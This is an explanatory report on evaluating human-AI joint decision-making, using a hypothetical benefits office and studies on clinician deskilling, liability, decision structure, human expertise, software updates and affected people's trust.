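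Real outcomes are the best evidence in principle, but they arrive late and unevenly. An investigation that clears a claimant reveals a false alarm within months, but a miss may never be discovered because nobody looks at the claim again. If the city counted only the errors it learned about this way, it would find 130 with A and 105 with B, and would choose B, the more harmful interface.

In medicine, harm can take years to appear, so researchers use earlier measures, such as how often doctors find adenomas, which are polyps that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas more often have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer. But many of the extra adenomas found with AI are very small, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI detection reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. Hospitals may be using different software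 by the time such a trial reports its results.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

A city that has paid for software and trained its staff will explain away a month of bad results. It should therefore decide before launch what results would make it suspend the software, and who has the authority to do so.

Suppose the city uses interface A and audits 500 decisions a month. It should expect 10 misses if nothing has changed, and 20 if caseworkers have become as likely to miss cases as they were without the software. A rule to stop at 17 misses would detect a change of that size 78% of the time in any month. Even if nothing has changed, the rule would trigger about 3% of the time, giving a 28% chance of at least one false stop in a year. The city could raise the limit, or start a larger audit after the first bad month and stop only if that confirms the problem.

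A rule based on totals won't catch a single catastrophic error or harm confined to a small group. The city needs separate rules for these, such as an immediate review after any death or eviction linked to a decision. It also needs a plan for handling claims if it suspends the software, because they would all return to unaided caseworkers. Before the launch, caseworkers' errors produced a harm total of 560 per 1,000 claims, and that total may be higher after they have worked with the software for years.

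### Loss of skill

The main evidence that people get worse at working alone after using AI comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. The clinics introduced AI that marks polyps on the screen, then switched it on or off depending on the day. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months afterwards.

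The fall of six percentage points is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), but the study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the later patients should have had more adenomas because more of them were men, but they were slightly younger, which should have meant fewer. After adjusting for sex and age group, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether the doctors had become less careful.

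It is also unclear how much harm the decline did. Doctors found almost the same average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, in the two periods (0.062 and 0.063 per examination), so they may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using AI, but their results after they stopped did not differ significantly from those at the start.

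The Norwegian results don't refute the Polish ones, because they are compatible with a fall to about 23% for the experienced doctors and the measure excluded the smallest polyps. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may therefore be a lapse of attention in doctors accustomed to AI help, which fades after they stop using it. Budzyń and Romańczyk told The Hospitalist that their finding was no reason to avoid AI.

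Even a temporary decline in unaided performance can distort an evaluation. On days with AI, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That was about three points higher than on days without AI in the same months, but about three points lower than before the AI arrived. The second difference was not significant. The city should measure its caseworkers' unaided accuracy before launch and continue to test it on randomly chosen claims. If unaided accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, a comparison with current unaided work would make interface A's benefit look like nine points instead of five.

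### Legal pressure to agree with the AI

Fear of a lawsuit could also change how people use advice. In mock-jury experiments from 2025, people judged radiologists who had missed a serious condition. When AI had correctly flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed, 72.9% sided with the patient, according to the Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026). Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that about half sided with the patient when the AI had missed the bleed too, and about a third when jurors also learned how often the AI's all-clear was wrong.

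These cases all involved a missed condition, so they can't show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed wrong advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation on chemotherapy dose. When the AI recommended the standard dose, US adults rated accepting it as more reasonable than rejecting it (5.45 against 4.74 on a seven-point scale), and German physicians agreed (6.03 against 5.31). When it recommended an unusual dose, the ratings for accepting and rejecting were about equal. Accepting the advice never carried a significant penalty, so a doctor worried about liability has more reason to agree with the AI than to disagree.

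Neither study measured whether doctors defer more because of this. If they do, laboratory tests will underestimate reliance, because participants don't risk being sued. More deference to warnings would sometimes be appropriate. Where a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, doctors should act on many warnings they think are probably wrong. But Michael Bernstein, who led the mock-jury research, fears that doctors will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves.

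Changes to the workflow may reduce the pressure. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a later experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, in which jurors' judgement of a radiologist who missed a brain bleed depended on how the AI fitted into the radiologist's work. Bettelheim reports that double-checking the AI's results could lower the risk of liability, if doctors have time. Until workflows change, a radiologist may face less blame for missing a bleed that the AI also missed than for missing one that the AI had flagged. The errors that the radiologist and the AI share are also the hardest for a hospital to find in its logs.

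## Where joint performance is the wrong target

Every test of joint performance compares people's decisions with the right answers. A city can work out whether it should have investigated a claim, and a hospital can usually find out whether a patient had cancer. Critics object that many important decisions have no right answer, and that even when a decision has one, accuracy leaves out things people have good reason to care about.

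### Decisions without an agreed right answer

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. Following the correct advice counts as appropriate reliance. But length was a poor reason to choose a path in a storm, and waiting or turning back might have been better than taking either path.

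Benk and Sokol explain the problem with a distinction from decision theory. In a *small-world* problem, people know what could happen and what the consequences would be, and they can in principle learn any missing probabilities. In a *large-world* problem, they don't know all the possibilities and may not have settled what they want. According to Benk and Sokol, the statistician Leonard Savage thought it "ridiculous" to apply expected utility theory to large worlds.

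They also distinguish three levels at which an AI could help with a decision:

- *Choice*: which of the available options is best? For the city, this is whether to investigate a claim or pay it.
- *Strategy*: how should the person decide? A caseworker could follow a rule, ask a colleague or defer to the software.
- *Structure*: what are the goals, the options and the criteria? The city might ask whether an investigation is a sensible response to a doubtful claim at all.

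Calibrating trust helps a person decide only whether to defer to the AI, and deferring is one strategy among several. It also assumes that somebody knows which outputs are correct and that the goals and options stay fixed. Conversation with an AI may change what a person wants, and then the standard for judging the advice changes too. Benk and Sokol raise the same objection to scoring outcomes. They argue that structuring the problem is the hard part of a large-world decision, and that many experiments remove this part by turning the problem into a small-world one.

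The city's test is open to this criticism. If the software offers only "investigate" and "pay", a score of 86% doesn't measure whether a phone call to the claimant would have settled most of the doubtful cases.

The hiker is a weaker example than Benk and Sokol suggest. They say nobody can answer which path will avoid a head injury, which is true for one hiker on one day. But a mountain rescue service with records of a thousand hikers could estimate which path is more dangerous in a storm. Tests of joint performance also average over many cases, so one unlucky result doesn't make a decision count as bad. The objection is stronger when someone is choosing a career, or a treatment near the end of life, because the right choice depends on what the person comes to value.

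### The case for stating payoffs

Defenders of outcome measures reply that nobody can say whether a person contributes to a decision without first stating what each outcome is worth. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, give the clearest argument for this. What a person knows has value for a decision only if it changes the action:

value of the person's knowledge = expected payoff of the best action given that knowledge − expected payoff, given the same knowledge, of the action the AI alone would have chosen

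Suppose the city's software puts the chance that a claim needs investigating at 60%, and a caseworker knows something that lowers it to 20%. If both kinds of error carry a loss of one point, the best action changes from investigating, with an expected loss of 0.8, to paying, with an expected loss of 0.2. The caseworker's knowledge reduces the expected loss by 0.6 points. If paying a claim that needs investigating carries a loss of ten points instead, paying has an expected loss of 2.0 and the city should investigate anyway. The same knowledge then doesn't improve the decision on this claim.

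Shah and colleagues found the same effect in data from five radiologists who each judged 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. When false alarms and misses counted equally, radiologists' opinions that improved the AI's predictions more also tended to be more valuable for decisions (an average correlation of 0.48). When a false alarm counted five times as much as a miss, the opinions had no estimated value for decisions in 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. A hospital that sent cases for review wherever radiologists knew something the AI didn't would then have wasted much of their time.

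This is a good argument for stating payoffs wherever people can roughly agree on them. An official who weights a miss at three and another who weights it at ten would both choose interface A, since B does less harm only when the weight is below about 1.7. But stating payoffs doesn't help with an option that nobody has listed. Even in the X-ray data, the "right answer" was the majority vote of the other four radiologists.

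Benk and Sokol say that the decision-theoretic framework of Guo and colleagues works "because, and only when, the decision problem is already settled". Matching faces and finding tumours are fairly well settled problems, and they accept that calibrated trust is useful for such problems. They are right that neither trust calibration nor an outcome score can serve as a general measure of decision support.

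### What a measure of process would look like

Benk and Sokol would judge a decision by whether its structure represents the person's goals and whether the person chose a suitable strategy. They concede that this is hard to accept in practice, because most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success. They don't offer a scale for measuring decisions this way, but researchers in other fields have begun to build some.

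For management decisions, *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) rates an AI's proposals on whether they satisfy all the constraints, whether managers could act on them and how well the AI justifies them. *Beyond Final Decisions* (2026) divides the review of a scientific paper into a summary, a critique, suggestions and a decision, and assesses each stage. But it judges the early stages partly by how much they contribute to the final decision, so it still needs a decision to compare with.

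People's decisions can also improve without a matching improvement in their reasoning. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) studied people who reported illegal online content and had to identify the legal provision that applied. An assistant built on "evaluative AI", which sets out evidence for and against possible answers, improved their accuracy and their handling of the AI's errors. Trained coders' ratings of their written explanations did not reliably improve. Either the assistant improved people's answers without improving their reasoning, or the ratings failed to detect better reasoning. A platform that has to justify removing someone's post would want to know which of these happened.

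The city could score caseworkers on whether they opened the payslips, considered contacting the claimant, and gave a reason that the evidence supports. Before relying on the score, it should use claims with known answers to check that caseworkers who score well make fewer mistakes. If they don't, the score is no better than a trust survey. Even a score that passes this check may stop predicting mistakes once caseworkers learn that opening the payslips earns a point.

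### When the AI does better alone

On average, people and AI together have done worse than the better of the two alone, and as AI improves, the AI is increasingly the better one. An evaluator who cares only about joint performance therefore seems bound to recommend removing the person.

Even the city's own figures don't justify removing the caseworkers. Under the city's weights, caseworkers using interface A do less harm than the software alone. The city could also let the software decide the typical claims and have caseworkers decide the atypical ones without advice. If the caseworkers judged as well as they do now, 89% of decisions would be right, more than with either interface. The law might still require someone to oversee the software's decisions.

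There are also reasons to keep a person involved that an accuracy score doesn't measure. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several human roles besides correcting errors, including making a system more resilient, justifying its decisions, protecting the dignity of those affected and taking responsibility. An evaluator can partly test each of the main reasons.

| Reason to keep a person | What an evaluator can test | What remains a matter of judgement |
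|---|---|---|
| Information only the person has | Whether people can tell apart cases that look identical to the AI | Whether to give the AI that information instead |
| Changed conditions | Decisions under new rules or while the AI is unavailable | Which unforeseen changes to prepare for |
| Contestability | How many wrong decisions an appeal reverses, and how quickly | Whether people are owed a human hearing that corrects no extra errors |
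| Accountability | Whether the responsible person has the time, information and authority to change the decision | Who ought to answer for a mistake |

The test for private information is the most developed. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) examined 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Physicians decided whether to admit each patient, a decision that can also be based on a standard risk score calculated from nine facts such as pulse and haemoglobin. Admitting everyone who scored above 7 would have been right for 79% of patients, compared with 55% for the physicians. But that rule would have sent home 27% of the patients who went on to need hospital care or had another bad outcome, whereas the physicians sent home about 1%. A more cautious rule, admitting everyone who scored above 1, would have been right for 60% of patients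 and sent home only 2% of those who needed admission.

Alur and colleagues then looked for pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. In 44 of 1,000 such pairs, the physicians had admitted one patient and discharged the other, and exactly one of the two had a bad outcome. If the physicians knew nothing beyond the nine facts, they would have admitted the patient with the bad outcome in about half of these pairs. They did so in 42 of the 44. For instance, they may have learned from talking to a patient that he took blood thinners, which make bleeding worse but aren't counted in the score.

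Some of this result may come from how the researchers defined a bad outcome, which included emergency treatment in hospital. Only admitted patients could receive that treatment, so admitting a patient may itself have made some decisions to admit look correct. Alur and colleagues reply that a separate specialist decided on treatment, and that they also counted discharged patients who died or returned within 30 days. This reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

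The comparison also used a simple score, and a newer system that reads a patient's whole record might take the blood thinners into account. A later paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), therefore examines whether human judgement improves on the best algorithm an organisation could feasibly use. If it does, the organisation still has to work out how to combine them.

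The city can test how caseworkers and software handle changed conditions by giving them claims under a new benefit rule that the software has not learned. It can also switch the software off for a day, which would expose any loss of skill. These exercises cover only changes that someone has thought of, so they will understate the value of a person who notices something unprecedented. They could also overstate it if caseworkers expect a trick during an exercise and reject a recommendation they would approve on an ordinary day.

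Contestability doesn't always require a person at the first decision. The city could let the software decide and have trained staff hear appeals. To compare the two arrangements, it could submit fictitious claims that both would decide wrongly, appeal against the decisions, and record how many were reversed and how quickly. If the software-first arrangement corrected more errors and did so faster, claimants would have less reason to insist on a caseworker at the start, though some would still think only a person should be able to take away their income.

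Of the reasons for keeping a person in the loop, accountability is the easiest for organisations to misuse. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes ways these arrangements fail, often for reasons outside the person's control, and warns against making that person a scapegoat. A caseworker with 20 seconds per claim can sign every decision without being able to prevent any errors. If the caseworker catches almost none of the errors planted as a test, the signature identifies someone to blame but does not protect claimants. Crootof and colleagues urge policymakers to regulate the whole system of person and machine instead of carelessly adding a person.

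### How far a result carries over

A test measures how particular people perform with one version of the software under one workload, and all of these change. In *Artificial intelligence software to detect small hepatic lesions on hepatobiliary-phase images*, 14 readers found more of the real liver lesions on average with the software's help. False alarms fell for nine of the ten more experienced radiologists but rose for most of the other four readers, who were general physicians and new trainees. A hospital staffed by trainees at night could not rely on the experienced readers' results. The task matters too, since *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support.

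Updates are the hardest change to allow for, because an update can make the AI more accurate and joint decisions worse. Suppose the city's software improves from 85% to 87% accuracy, but a larger share of its remaining errors are on claims that caseworkers also get wrong. If caseworkers still accept and reject its advice at the same rates in each kind of disagreement, joint accuracy can fall.

| Per 1,000 claims | Before the update | After the update |
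|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 700 | 760 |
| Only the software right | 150 | 110 |
| Only the caseworker right | 100 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 90 |
| Right decisions, software alone | 850 | 870 |
| Right decisions, interface A | 850 | 860 |
| Right decisions, interface B | 860 | 854 |

The update changed Interface B from the more accurate interface to the less accurate one, although nobody's behaviour changed. Its users are good at catching errors they can recognise, and the update removed most of those errors.

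Real updates do change which cases an AI gets wrong. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of a commercial mammography AI on 117,709 past examinations from Norway. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. For the 200 interval cancers, which doctors found later, the figure barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. But 23 of these interval cancers moved up to the highest score and 24 moved down from it.

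Both radiologists had originally read 20 of those 24 mammograms as normal. The older version might have prompted them to look again, and the newer one would have been less likely to. Many of the 23 that moved up had probably been read as normal too, so the update may have done no harm overall. But a radiologist who had learned where the old version was weak would have to learn this again for the new one.

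*Clinical Comparison of Two Versions of a Commercial Artificial Intelligence System* reports that an update to software that finds aneurysms on brain scans reduced false alarms per scan by 24%, with almost the same sensitivity, but changed where in the brain the false alarms occur. A reader used to dismissing marks in one area might dismiss a real aneurysm there after the update.

Users may not notice when an update makes a system worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier research in which people often kept trusting a system after its performance fell, so a trust survey would give the city little warning.

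The city doesn't need a full trial after every update. It can run the new version on the 1,000 test claims, for which it already has caseworkers' first judgements, and fill in the first four rows of the table within a day. If the new version makes errors on different claims, the city should test people again, even if the software's accuracy has risen. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, the model's accuracy was retested after changes to its architecture but not after corrections to the code. That rule makes sense for the software alone, but a redesigned screen can change what people do with the same advice, just as one changed the airport officers' trust in the face matcher.

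People's response can also change while the software stays the same. Wang and Baiocchi show how to separate the effect of habituation from other causes. Suppose the software's benefit falls from six points at launch to two points six months later, but caseworkers seeing it for the first time in month six gain five points. Of the four-point fall, one point comes from other changes, such as harder claims or a heavier workload, and three come from habituation. To reduce habituation, the city could retrain experienced staff or show advice only on the claims where it helps most. Wang and Baiocchi assume that the software stays fixed, so an update during the six months would invalidate the calculation.

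### The trust of people affected by a decision

Claimants, patients and defendants never see most of what an operator sees, and they want different things from the system than the operator does. A caseworker's trust is about whether the software will help with the work, while a claimant may want to know whether the office will treat her fairly and whether she can do anything if it doesn't.

In *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven people who develop or manage AI systems and seven who had been subject to AI-assisted decisions, mostly about jobs. The developers saw interaction with the system as a way to explore its recommendations, while the people subject to decisions wanted interaction so that they could negotiate or object. One of them described feeling "filtered out". Several developers thought that openness about how their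 team worked would build trust, but none of the people subject to decisions mentioned this. One of them would have preferred a decision made entirely by a person or entirely by a machine, because nobody had defined who did what when the two were combined.

Seven interviews can't show how common these views are, and four of the seven people had a background in computing or engineering. But *Where is this coming from?* (Balloli, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports similar demands from a very different group. Its US focus groups included 24 people, among them pregnant women and new mothers, clinicians, and health workers such as doulas, who discussed an AI tool that would answer questions on pregnancy. Participants wanted to see where its answers came from and to have some recourse if it failed. Accurate answers were necessary but not enough, partly because of a history of unequal treatment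 in American maternity care. The tool would inform patients rather than advise clinicians, so the findings apply to decision support only by analogy.

Claimants should be asked in a survey whether they knew that the city used software, received a reason they understood and had a chance to respond to it. Their trust, like the caseworkers', can be misplaced. Vereschak and colleagues cite research in which people overtrusted AI in financial decisions because they saw it as a higher authority. The city should therefore compare what claimants believe about appeals with how often appeals correct a mistake.

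Accuracy still matters to the people affected, because a polite hearing does little for a family that wrongly loses its benefits. Unlike surveys, tests of joint performance give claimants evidence about how often the process reaches the right decision.

### Synergy as evidence of a reliable process

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) argues that synergy, which it calls complementarity, is a poor goal but a useful sign that a process is reliable. The argument draws on reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On this view, a patient or judge is justified in accepting a joint decision if the person and the AI that made it form a reliable process for that kind of task.

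Past synergy is one piece of evidence that a decision process is reliable, because it implies that the process would have been less accurate without either the person or the AI. But synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. Nobody can improve on an AI that makes no mistakes, yet deferring to it would be perfectly reliable. A person who is right 40% of the time and an AI that is right 45% of the time achieve synergy if they reach 50% together, but nobody should rely on the result. Ferrario and colleagues therefore also count as evidence whether the process meets the standards of its field, for example by predicting the right thing and handling uncertainty properly, and whether the organisation trains users, monitors results and controls updates.

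They also object that synergy ignores cost, and propose subtracting it:

net gain = (errors of the better one alone − errors of the two together) − λ × cost of working together

The organisation chooses λ (lambda), the smallest improvement it will accept for each unit of cost. Interface B makes ten fewer errors per 1,000 claims than the software alone. If caseworkers spend three minutes on each claim, avoiding those ten errors takes 50 hours, or five hours per error. The city has to decide whether avoiding an error is worth that much time, and publish the figure. In an example from Ferrario and colleagues, a forensic examiner and a voice-recognition tool nearly always agree, and pursuing the small gain from combining them would delay court cases. The laboratory would do better to define when the tool is valid and have experts check one another's work.

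This account explains why a regulator should not require synergy, a requirement Ferrario and colleagues warn against. Under such a rule, a developer could pass by pairing a weak AI with weak users, while a hospital with a nearly perfect AI would fail. But the account gives no fixed weights to the kinds of evidence, so an organisation with poor test results could point to its training records and update policy and call the process reliable, as the city could with its compliance file. The checklist Ferrario and colleagues propose partly guards against this because it covers the performance of the person, the AI and the two together, including for different groups of people.

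Reliability also describes the whole process, but a person affected by it cares about one decision. A claimant who knows that the process is right 86% of the time still has good reason to appeal if the decision in her case was based on someone else's payslip.
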